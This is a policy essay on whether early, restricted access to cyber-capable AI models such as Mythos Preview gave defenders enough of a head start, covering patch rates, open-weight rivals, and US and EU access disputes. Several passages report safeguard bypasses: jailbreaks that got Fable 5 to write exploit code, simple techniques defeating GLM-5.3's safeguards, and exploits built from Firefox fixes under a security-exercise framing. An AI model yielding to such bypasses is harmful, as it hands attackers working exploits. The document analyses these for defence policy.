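Counts of bugs and patches are only indirect evidence about attacks. VulnCheck tried to measure the connection between the bugs and attacks by tracking 442 CVE entries that it could attribute to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all CVEs published in 2026. It knew of only two that had been used in attacks, and took this as a sign that the flaws were of little use to attackers.

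The same figure could be good news, since the purpose of finding flaws early is to fix them before anyone attacks. Attackers also ignore most published flaws, whoever finds them, so two in 442 is informative only when compared with the rate for similar flaws found by other people. One of the two was in Ghost, a program for publishing websites, and let anyone read a site's database without logging in. That case shows that finding a flaw first doesn't guarantee protection, but it would count more against the programme if the attacks came before the patch than if they hit sites that hadn't installed it.

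In the most concrete case of a prevented crime, a bank used Mythos Preview to help detect a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer and stopped the payment. A criminal had broken into a customer's email account and made phone calls posing as someone else to arrange the transfer. The bank was a Glasswing partner that Anthropic did not name.

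## Is the head start long enough?

Defenders using Mythos Preview found flaws much faster than maintainers could fix them. The benefit of early access therefore depends on how long attackers go without an equivalent model, a period known as the defenders' head start.

### A simple model

Suppose a scan finds N serious flaws. The finders report r of them to maintainers each day, maintainers take d days to patch each one, and attackers catch up after L days. A report sent in the last d days comes too late, because the patch won't be ready. Only reports from the first L − d days count, so the share of flaws closed in time is at most

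r(L − d) / N

The share can't exceed 1, and it is zero if writing a patch takes at least as long as the head start.

By 22 May, 45 days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws in open-source software, so r is about 11.8 a day. It estimated that its scan had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in all, and maintainers took an average of 14 days to patch one. If the head start lasted 63 days, from 7 April to the public release of Fable 5 on 9 June, only flaws reported in the first 49 days would have had patches in time. That is about 577 flaws, or 15% of the total. Reporting all 3,900 would have taken about 331 days, until early March 2027.

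The assumption that maintainers patch every flaw within two weeks is probably the largest source of error. If they had, they would have patched about 365 serious flaws by 22 May, but Anthropic knew of only 75 that had been patched. The two-week average presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had patched, which leaves out the slow ones. If the same shortfall had continued until 9 June, the share patched in time would have been about 3%. Anthropic's count probably missed some unannounced patches, so the true figure was probably between 3% and 15%.

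The model also assumes that users install each patch immediately. Allowing 30 days for installation would cut the 15% to about 6%.

The estimate of 331 days assumed a constant reporting rate and was probably optimistic. Anthropic wanted to report faster, but its dashboard shows that it slowed down. It reported about 35 flaws of all severities a day up to 22 May and about 21 a day from then until 2 November.

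Anthropic may also have started reporting before 7 April, since by late May it had been scanning open-source projects for a few months. An earlier start would make little difference to the share closed in time. If reporting started 30 days earlier, the daily reporting rate falls to about seven and the head start grows to 93 days, so the share is still 14%. At that rate, reporting everything would take about 18 months.

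An unpatched flaw doesn't always lead to an attack, because attackers still have to find it and have a reason to use it. The model also counts a flaw in a little-used program the same as one in a library that billions of devices use, and it leaves out everything that Glasswing's partners fixed in their own products.

In the next table, N stays at 3,900 and d at 14 days, while the reporting rate and the head start vary. The 23-day head start runs to the end of April, by which time OpenAI had released GPT-5.5. The 143-day head start runs to 28 August, about when the Chinese company Z.ai released the files of its open-weight model GLM-5.3. The 214-day head start is seven months, the longer end of AISI's July estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

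| Serious flaws reported per day | 23 days | 63 days | 143 days | 214 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.8 (the rate up to 22 May) | 3% | 15% | 39% | 60% |
| 23.6 (double) | 5% | 30% | 78% | 100% |
| 47.1 (four times) | 11% | 59% | 100% | 100% |

Closing every flaw within 63 days would have required about 80 reports a day, nearly seven times the actual rate. Halving the patching time to a week would have raised the share of flaws closed in that time only from 15% to 17%. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down, and sending them twice as many reports could make each patch take longer. A longer head start helps without adding to their work. If the government's 30 days of access had been taken from the partners' 63, the share would have fallen to about 6%.

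Nine weeks was far too short for volunteer-run projects, but it may be enough for well-staffed organisations that fix their own code, such as Mozilla.

### When do attackers catch up?

The public release of Fable 5 did not give attackers everything that Glasswing's partners had, because the model's safeguards block dual-use security work. But from 9 June, attackers could buy the model and start looking for ways around those safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple bypass techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models in tests by Anthropic's staff. Skilled attackers would try more advanced techniques, and AISI has found a way past every system it has tested. The defenders' head start may therefore have ended soon after 9 June against patient, skilled attackers and much later against ordinary criminals.

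Rival companies had begun to catch up before then, starting with OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5. By late June, OpenAI had improved GPT-5.5-Cyber, and it beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). SC Magazine UK reported that GPT-5.6 had overtaken Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

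OpenAI kept GPT-5.5-Cyber and the strongest security functions of GPT-5.6 for vetted users. Their head start continues after a rival's release if the rival's safeguards hold. But each release gives attackers another set of safeguards to try, and they only need to get past the weakest.

If someone stole a model's files, defenders would lose their head start over the thief and might not find out for months. A stolen login would do less damage, because the developer can cancel it. If a developer publishes its model's files, defenders lose their head start over all attackers, and the developer can't reverse the decision.

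### How far behind are open-weight models?

AISI's range of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. On short tasks that each test one skill, AISI found that GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model released in June, performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the longer simulated attacks, it matched a model almost seven months older. CAISI (2026) independently judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was also four months older. AISI warned that these results did not show whether open-weight developers could repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

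The next leading open-weight model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came closer. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, whereas the first version of Mythos Preview finished it three times. But on ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most serious outcome the test measures. The leading models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

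Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the model's files for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, which amounted to a small early-access programme with a head start of 14 days. If patches take 14 days, the model above gives a share of zero.

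Whether GLM-5.3 has matched Mythos Preview is disputed. Fasano and colleagues say that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived" and that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their tests. But Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3 where the best closed models stood six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Counting back from August, that means January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Both findings could be right if GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview but succeeds less often. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in presenting open-weight models as dangerous.

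If Anthropic is right, the head start over people using open-weight models lasted less than five months. Anthropic had expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months. The Five Eyes, an alliance of American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand intelligence agencies, had expected less time. On 23 June, *'Act now'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported the alliance's warning that AI models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep such capabilities from malicious users.

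Defenders also gain from an open release. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai argues open-source developers and small security teams, not just a few companies with closed models, should have advanced tools. Both such a team and its attackers can now find unreported flaws in the team's software more easily.

### How a patch can help attackers

Until users install a patch, attackers can work backwards from it to the flaw and attack the old version.

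In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could build working exploits from Firefox's public security fixes. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before users receive the finished update. For each of six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, the researchers gave GLM-5.3 only the information available on the day of release, including fixes planned for later versions. They allowed it up to 48 hours.

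GLM-5.3 broke into all six targets. It built a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards stopped them.

The first flaw was usually not enough, because Firefox's other protections still kept the model from the file. In the most recent versions, it had to combine a flaw revealed by a fix with a second, unpublished one. The researchers reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which patched it on 27 October. Their work on Firefox cost more than $100,000 in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic practice environment, so a criminal starting from nothing would pay more than $1,000 for the first attack. Similar attacks on Chrome failed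 after about $100,000 of computing.

Early-access programmes can worsen this problem before they ease it. A maintainer who publishes 50 fixes gives attackers 50 clues to use against anyone who hasn't installed the fixes. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship and moving them from test versions to users faster. Keeping source code secret offers less protection than it used to, since Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work backwards from Windows updates without it.

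Figures on real attacks show that the time available to defenders was already shrinking before Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives Google's estimates of the average time from a patch's release to the first attack on the flaw it fixes, which fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the 2025 average at minus seven days, meaning that attacks began, on average, a week before there was a patch. These averages cover only flaws that attackers exploited, and most flaws are never exploited. Installing patches faster wouldn't have stopped the attacks that came before a patch, but finding the flaws before attackers did might have.

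CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use. The median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance there fell from 8.5 days to 5, according to the security company Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026). *Mean Time to Breach* (Vakulov, 2026) cites a survey in which about half of organisations took five days or more to patch their systems, so many would still be unprotected when such a flaw entered the catalogue. Rapid7 also counted 146 newly published serious flaws that attackers used in 2025, up from 71 the year before but still only 0.8% of those published.

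### After GLM-5.3

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who supports open models, argued a little over a month after the release of GLM-5.3 that little had changed, and that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had been open-weight in April. By 30 October he was less sure. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical flaws made public that month, which some people called "Black October". He still expected the industry to cope, but no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word for such an expensive and turbulent adjustment.

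Neither Lambert's original argument nor Black October shows whether the head start was long enough. The October wave consisted mainly of newly published flaws, and a flaw may be published because defenders found it first. Lambert mentions a suspected theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but criminals were robbing such exchanges long before AI could help them.

The relative calm in September is weak evidence of what would have happened in April, because Glasswing's partners had been fixing their software for almost five months by the time GLM-5.3 came out. If attackers found less than people had feared, one possible reason is that the head start worked.

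### The adaptation buffer and the defender's window

This period has two common names, which describe slightly different things. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, set out the idea of an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* in 2025, before Delaney and Acharya applied it to unreleased models. She was arguing against trying to permanently stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, but reaching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper every year. A government might be able to restrict the few most advanced models, but stopping people from ever using AI to attack a power grid would require increasingly intrusive controls that would work less and less well.

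Toner would use the delay to prepare. This buffer starts when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability, which may be before any model has it, and ends when that capability is widely available. Slowing the spread for a while and forecasting better would both lengthen it. Much of the preparation, such as training the operators of critical infrastructure and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack, needs no AI. The model above leaves out this work because it counts only patches. A hospital that can restore its records from a backup is better protected even if its software has as many flaws as before.

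OpenAI's "defender's window" is narrower, defined in *The defender's window is closing* as the lead that defenders with frontier models have over attackers with open-weight ones. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote on 17 August that open-weight models were only a few months behind. He urged companies to start by giving their security teams an AI agent and letting it search their most important systems.

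OpenAI tried this on itself in a sprint involving more than 250 people, and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. It also found that 37% of its findings were duplicates and that some patches its engineers had approved weren't yet running on all its systems. OpenAI sells the tools it recommends, and few organisations can assign 250 people to such a sprint. But even with some of the best models and full control of its own code, the company had trouble with the same slow steps as everyone else.

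The two ideas also differ in what happens when a better model arrives. Toner's buffer applies to one capability and ends once that capability has spread. OpenAI's window could stay open indefinitely if defenders always get the next model first. But a permanent lead is useful only if defenders can deal with the flaws each model finds before attackers get a similar model. At May's reporting rate and with a lead of 143 days, defenders could close at most about 1,500 serious open-source flaws per generation of models, and any others found would add to the backlog.

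### Lasting gains, or a race that restarts?

Some people expect defenders to gain a permanent advantage. Anthropic thinks developers with models like Mythos will be able to catch bugs before they ship. This would remove most of the modelled delays, because a flaw that never reaches users needs no report to a maintainer, no patch and no installation. Attackers would also have no earlier version to compare with the fixed one. Buterin's case for defence also depends on catching bugs before release.

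Brockman says OpenAI is training models to write code that is more secure than anything people write. He also expects AI to make formal verification practical, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. Such a proof would rule out whole classes of flaw, however capable an attacker's model was.

These arguments are strongest for new software from developers who use the tools, and much weaker for systems that are already running. OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* acknowledges that operators can't patch some systems without interrupting essential services, and tells them to protect those systems in other ways. For example, the maker of a pump controller can use AI to write much safer software for its next model, but a water company may keep the old controller for another 15 years.

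Better code also won't fix a badly configured network. When Brockman had GPT-5.6 Sol check his personal website, it found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and fixed them in about an hour, which supports his optimism. But one issue was a missing setting to stop people forging email from him, and another was an unencrypted connection between two services. A proof about the website's code would not have revealed either of these.

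A stronger model can also find routes that a weaker one missed. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described tests on a simulated network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A company that checked a similar network with GPT-5.6 Sol in August might have concluded that the network was safe, a few weeks before OpenAI released a model that could break in.

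Each flaw that defenders remove stays removed, and a well-maintained program should have fewer left for the next model to find. But nobody knows how many flaws remain in most software, and each stronger model may expose some that earlier ones could not, so defenders may have to repeat much of the work. Repairs have not kept pace so far, as Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* also concludes.

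## Who is left out, and how much does it matter?

Most of the organisations that depend on these repairs have never had early access. The US Census Bureau counts more than 90,000 local governments, the Environmental Protection Agency about 50,000 community water systems, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation about 4,000 community banks, and the American Hospital Association about 6,000 hospitals. Some of these overlap, since many local governments run water systems, but together they come to well over 100,000 organisations in the United States alone. Project Glasswing had about 200 members worldwide, and hardly any town water companies would have met its criterion for how many people an attack could affect. Anthropic wrote of "millions of organizations and developers" who are vulnerable to attack.

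Small organisations can be hard to replace. Romero Rainey (2025), head of the Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA), told Congress that community banks are the only banks with a physical presence in one in three US counties. In April 2026 the heads of several big banks discussed Mythos at the White House with Anthropic, the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve. According to American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models*, community bankers worried about protecting themselves while large banks got an early look. Independent Banker's *ICBA ensures community bank perspective is represented in AI security discussions* describes how the ICBA lobbied Glasswing's members on community banks' behalf and recruited nearly 100 bankers from 39 states to advise on AI.

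American Banker's headline overstates what the bankers then won, since the June executive order offers them covered frontier models only "where appropriate".

### When a vendor's fix is enough

The main argument for a short list of members is that they repair software everyone else relies on. Suppose a clerk at a small bank uses Firefox. When Mozilla fixes a flaw that Mythos Preview found, the browser downloads the new version and the clerk gets the fix when it restarts. The bank doesn't even need to know the flaw existed, and giving it Mythos Preview to search Firefox too would add almost nothing.

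The same bank could have other weaknesses that no browser maker can fix.

| Weakness at the bank | Why Mozilla's work doesn't help | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| A loan program that a contractor wrote ten years ago | Nobody else uses the program, so no vendor scans it | A scan of the code, and a programmer to repair it |
| A network that lets any office computer reach the customer database | Each product works as designed, but the bank connected them badly | Someone who knows the network and can change its settings |
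| A door-entry system whose maker has stopped issuing updates | There is no new version to install | Replacing the system or cutting it off from the network |
| A password that an employee typed into a fake login page | The attacker logs in as the employee | A second login step that resists phishing |

A strong model would help most with the loan program and the network. It would do little about the door-entry system or the password, which need money and ordinary precautions. Frank Elderson, a board member of the European Central Bank, similarly told banks that couldn't get Mythos, "Lack of access is not an excuse for inaction," according to Raconteur's *Anthropic denies EU access to Mythos so OpenAI rides to the rescue*.

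The argument for selectivity is therefore stronger when more of an organisation's software comes from vendors. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House launches GOLD EAGLE AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026) notes that banks increasingly depend on cloud providers, software vendors and financial technology firms. If a vendor that serves 500 small banks has early access, its fixes could protect all of them. Anthropic seems to have considered this when choosing members, since many of the organisations it added in June maintain code that others use. But a bank doesn't benefit in this way if its vendor lacks early access, and it benefits late if it installs updates slowly. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, warned in November that AI is shortening the time before attackers exploit flaws, according to Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026).

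### Which American agencies had Mythos

Many banks and power plants look to CISA for advice on what to fix first, but CISA was left out at the start. On 21 April, two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that CISA could not use the model, although Anthropic had briefed it on what the model could do. By then, CAISI was reportedly testing Mythos Preview, and the Treasury was negotiating for access.

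The NSA was already using Anthropic's Mythos model, even though the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, had moved in February to cut off Anthropic as a "supply chain risk". Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) cites one source who said that other parts of the department were using the model too. Meanwhile, the department was arguing in court that using Anthropic's tools threatened national security.

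The agency that breaks into foreign networks had the model before CISA, which helps American hospitals and utilities. It isn't clear why CISA had to wait. Anthropic and CISA declined to comment, and Axios could not establish whether turmoil inside CISA had slowed it down.

By July, CISA was also using Mythos. *CISA Deploys Anthropic's Mythos AI to Hunt Vulnerabilities in U.S. Government Code* (Paganini, 2026) relays a Reuters report that a CISA team was scanning federal agencies' code with the model and had found a large number of vulnerabilities. Reuters' sources did not say how serious these were or which agencies' code the team had scanned. The work protects the federal government first, and it helps an organization such as a county hospital only if that organization uses the same code.

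### The EU's five-month wait

Few public bodies outside the US are known to have had access to these models. The table combines AISI's own accounts with press reports on the other two bodies.

| Body | Model | When | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and several later models | From spring 2026 | Voluntary testing, sometimes with safeguards off |
| NATO | Mythos | Reported in June | Not given |
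| ENISA (EU) | OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra | Before 10 September | Not given |
| ENISA (EU) | Mythos 5 | By 10 September | Testing, after talks on how far ENISA could use it; no access to Mythos 5.1 |

OpenAI offered the EU access to a model early on. Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is offering Europe access to its cybersecurity AI model*, reports that on 11 May the company promised access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, but Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026) names the ordinary GPT-5.5. Anyone could already buy GPT-5.5, so an offer of that model alone would have given the EU little new.

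Anthropic was slower. It had met EU officials several times by then, but TechRepublic's *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns to ChatGPT 5.5* says the two sides had not directly discussed giving European bodies access to Mythos. At the end of May, Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask for it, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).

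In June Anthropic agreed to give ENISA access. The Financial Times reported that the agency already had it, but that appears to have been premature. The US government then barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5. Two weeks later it began to relax the ban, starting with certain US organisations, according to Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026). Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the EU were still negotiating how much ENISA could use the model after Washington lifted the restrictions on foreign customers. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing the model. AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) adds that ENISA had received OpenAI's latest models earlier.

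That was 156 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and three months after selected partners got Mythos 5, as Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) points out. It was about two weeks after Z.ai released the files of GLM-5.3. If Anthropic's researchers are right about that model, attackers could download an equivalent of Mythos Preview before the EU's cybersecurity agency could use Anthropic's model.

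The wait probably did less damage than those dates suggest. Europeans who use Firefox got Mozilla's fixes at the same time as Americans. Some foreign companies had joined Glasswing in June, so they may have had the model before their governments did. GPT-5.5 was also a good substitute for many tasks. It passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tests, according to Raconteur, and did better than Mythos Preview on some measures. The main loss was in systems that only European authorities would think of checking, such as a national tax office's custom software, and OpenAI's models could have done some of that checking.

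The EU's dependence on American decisions is a more lasting problem. Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) reports that the EU presented its own plan in July while still relying on American models. Other governments want a say before Washington sets the rules. *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) quotes Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, who told Axios that partners should take part in the process "rather than having something that gets imposed".

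In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the unpublished White House framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, even AISI could lose some of its pre-release testing, since a developer might have to choose between the American review and the British one.

### RUSI on access and national security

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary by Louise Marie Hurel for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, argues that governments increasingly treat access to frontier models as a national-security matter. She calls this "securitisation". Once officials describe something as an urgent threat, a small group can make decisions about it with less debate and disclosure than usual.

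Hurel expects three kinds of harm. First, access becomes fragmented, because each company sets its own tiers and people it turns down may have no way to appeal. Second, countries outside the US feel excluded, and either try to build their own models or turn to Chinese open-weight ones. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Third, without common standards, each AI company has to negotiate with the US government alone, which makes it easier for the government to shape what the company sells.

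She accepts that there are good reasons to vet users and give some of them stronger models than others, but she objects to how governments and companies decide. The EU's AI Act also lets officials demand access to a model, but it sets out their powers in a published law, whereas the American threshold is classified. She wants governments and companies to agree on published criteria for who counts as a trusted partner, set time limits on access, and grant no more access than the task requires.

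The companies have since met part of this demand. Anthropic's October rules state each tier's requirements, so a rejected applicant can at least see which condition it may have failed. The government's criteria for trusted partners remain secret, so Hurel's June criticism still applies in full to them. But publishing criteria would do little for a hospital that can't meet them. Her fear that attention to frontier models distracts from basic problems such as weak authentication, phishing and insecure suppliers is more relevant to that hospital. Attackers also don't always need the strongest model. Hurel cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets.

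### Competitors and customers

Early access can be valuable commercially as well as for security. A security firm with Mythos can offer its clients tests that a rival without it can't. A partner might also be tempted to use a general-purpose model for other work, such as building its next product, although Anthropic's rules restrict its vetted users to defence.

AI companies have reasons to favour large businesses that already pay them. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a July CNBC report, says that Anthropic and OpenAI often included major enterprise customers when choosing who could use their strongest models. Some of Glasswing's launch partners also sell cloud access to Anthropic's models.

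The selection of Microsoft and Google doesn't prove favouritism. Billions of people use their software, so anyone choosing on security grounds alone would also pick them. A better test would compare the organisations that got in with similar ones that applied and failed, but Anthropic hasn't named most of Glasswing's members. Open applications with published conditions, which both companies now use for most of their tiers, leave less room for favouritism than private invitations.

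Government selection could reduce the companies' influence, but it may replace one kind of favouritism with another. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in late June OpenAI said only customers approved by the Trump administration could use its new GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI objected to making this the long-term default. A White House official told CNBC that the administration doesn't approve releases by private companies. The official's statement and OpenAI's could both be literally true, since approving a model's customers is different from approving its release, but the distinction would matter little to a company waiting for permission to buy the model.

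In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* said membership of the trusted-partner programme might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", and described confusion about the programme outside the administration. This confusion, like the secrecy of the framework, favours large firms, since a ten-person security firm may not know whom to ask about joining. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, who otherwise praised the June order, warned in American Banker that the review process could become a gatekeeping system that favours established companies.

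### The case for keeping the group small

More users mean more chances of misuse and stolen logins, but limiting access to a small group doesn't guarantee that only its members will use the model. In April, when only a few dozen organisations had Mythos Preview, people outside the programme were using it regularly, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Computerworld. Bloomberg's source supplied screenshots and said these outsiders weren't using the model for cybersecurity. That account includes no evidence that they harmed anyone.

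Widening access increases some risks much more than others. Most users never hold the model's files, so another thousand users would add little to the risk that someone steals the model. But they would create more lists of unpatched flaws. A careless user could leak such a list, and cancelling that user's account would not undo the leak.

A rough way to weigh a new member is to compare two quantities. Let B be the harm that the member would prevent by using the model over a year. Let p be the chance that its access falls into the wrong hands in that time, and H the extra harm an attacker could then do, beyond what the attacker could do with other available models. Admitting the member makes sense if

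B > p × H

For a water company with no security staff, B is close to zero, because nobody there could act on what the model found. For a firm that looks after 500 clinics, B could be large, and the firm may also guard its logins better. H was probably high in April, when attackers had nothing like Mythos Preview, and has fallen now that they can download GLM-5.3. So the case for limiting access to a small group is strongest just after a company develops a new capability and weakens as attackers catch up, after which the same restrictions mostly hold back defenders.

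### Protection without access

An organisation that couldn't use Mythos safely can still benefit if someone else uses it on its behalf. CISA's work on federal code is one model. A state government could do the same for its counties, or a banking association for its members' custom loan programs. A small bank would probably benefit more from a yearly scan and two weeks of a contractor's time than from its own access to the model.

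The American Banker opinion article *The banking industry is not ready for a world of AI-boosted hackers* calls for flaws found by models like Mythos to be shared quickly with smaller banks, in enough detail to act on. It proposes using FS-ISAC, through which financial firms share information about threats, and says the body needs more resources and a clearer mandate. Sending thousands of banks the full details of an unpatched flaw would almost certainly reveal it to some attackers too. Before a patch exists, it would be safer to send only instructions for reducing the danger, such as which feature to switch off. Once a patch is available, a small bank mainly needs to know that it is urgent.

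Volunteer maintainers have a different problem, which is that many already get more reports than they can handle. In early November, almost 4,500 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them had no known patch. If each took an engineer three days to check, fix and test, the work would take one engineer about 60 years at 220 working days a year, and would cost about $12 million at a salary of $200,000. The three days and the salary are guesses, and a new engineer would first have to learn each program. But even if the true cost were several times higher, it would be less than Glasswing's $100 million in usage credits. Those credits pay for computing, but these maintainers mostly lack time.

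Small utilities and local governments also need people who can visit, rearrange a network and disconnect equipment that nobody can update. CISA could provide more of this help, but by April it had lost more than a third of its workforce, and President Trump had proposed cutting its next budget by up to $707 million. In May, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that the agency planned to hire more than 300 people. CISA had still not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025.

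## Who can refuse or withdraw early access?

No US law gives a security team or a testing institute the right to use a company's unreleased model. Organisations with early access have it because the developer agreed to share the model, and during 2026 many also began to need the government's agreement.

### What the company decides

A developer decides whether to share a model at all, and in August OpenAI withheld Astra even from its vetted defenders. The developer also chooses which version to share, as Anthropic did when it gave ENISA access to Mythos 5 but not Mythos 5.1. It sets the start date, picks the users and limits what they may do with the model. It can also restrict whether they share what they find. Security Boulevard (2026) reported on 20 May that Anthropic was allowing Glasswing's partners to share findings they had made with Mythos, which implies that it had restricted such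 sharing for the first six weeks.

The developer can also end access at any time. Mythos runs on computers that Anthropic or its cloud providers control, so Anthropic can cut a member off immediately. The member keeps its findings and patches, but any unfinished scan stops. A defender who has downloaded an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 doesn't run this risk, because nobody can take the files back.

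A security team that a developer turns down can reapply, try a rival company, or use a public model with its safeguards on. Competition between developers helps. For example, OpenAI was offering the EU a model while Anthropic was still holding back. A testing institute can wait for the public release and test the model as an ordinary customer, with the safeguards on. It can also test open-weight models without asking anyone, as AISI and CAISI could with Kimi K3. But neither institute can compel a company to hand over a closed model. An administration could also close CAISI, because Congress has never established it in law, as Insurance Journal pointed out in May.

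Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other nonprofits, including Consumer Reports, made a similar complaint to the Senate in September. They wrote that voluntary transparency goes only as far as the companies allow, and asked for mandatory, independent audits.

### The White House objects to a wider rollout

The Trump administration was seeking wider access to Mythos for itself when officials met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). On 29 April an official said the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give the model to about 70 more organisations, Lowenkron and Anderson report in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. The plan would have brought the total to roughly 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s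 plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

The two positions were probably connected. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials feared Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without affecting the government's use. Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*. Officials also had reason to worry about security, because a few unauthorised people had got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

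Trump had not yet signed Executive Order 14409, and the reports mention no legal power behind the objection. Anthropic nevertheless did not announce an expansion until 2 June, when it added about 150 organisations. It said this followed several weeks of close collaboration with the US government, among others. So the White House at most delayed the expansion, and the eventual one was twice as large. But the delay may have harmed the organisations that were waiting. An organisation admitted on 2 June had seven days with Mythos Preview before Fable 5 reached the public, instead of the 40 it would have had if admitted on 30 April. Anthropic may have caused some of that delay itself, because it might not have been ready to admit everyone in April.

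### The June directive

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government went much further and directed Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic received the directive on Friday 12 June, three days after it released both models. The Commerce Department issued it under its power to control exports of sensitive technology. US export law can treat sharing such technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the ban also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

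Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for businesses, describes the restrictions on these models as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. The June order had ruled out using its own review system to create a mandatory licence, but the government could still require one under the separate export-control law. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the restrictions, he wrote that a licence was "no longer required" to export the models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

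The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon, which is a Glasswing partner and one of Anthropic's main backers. Amazon's researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) says a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and worries about Chinese access to Mythos reportedly alarmed the administration.

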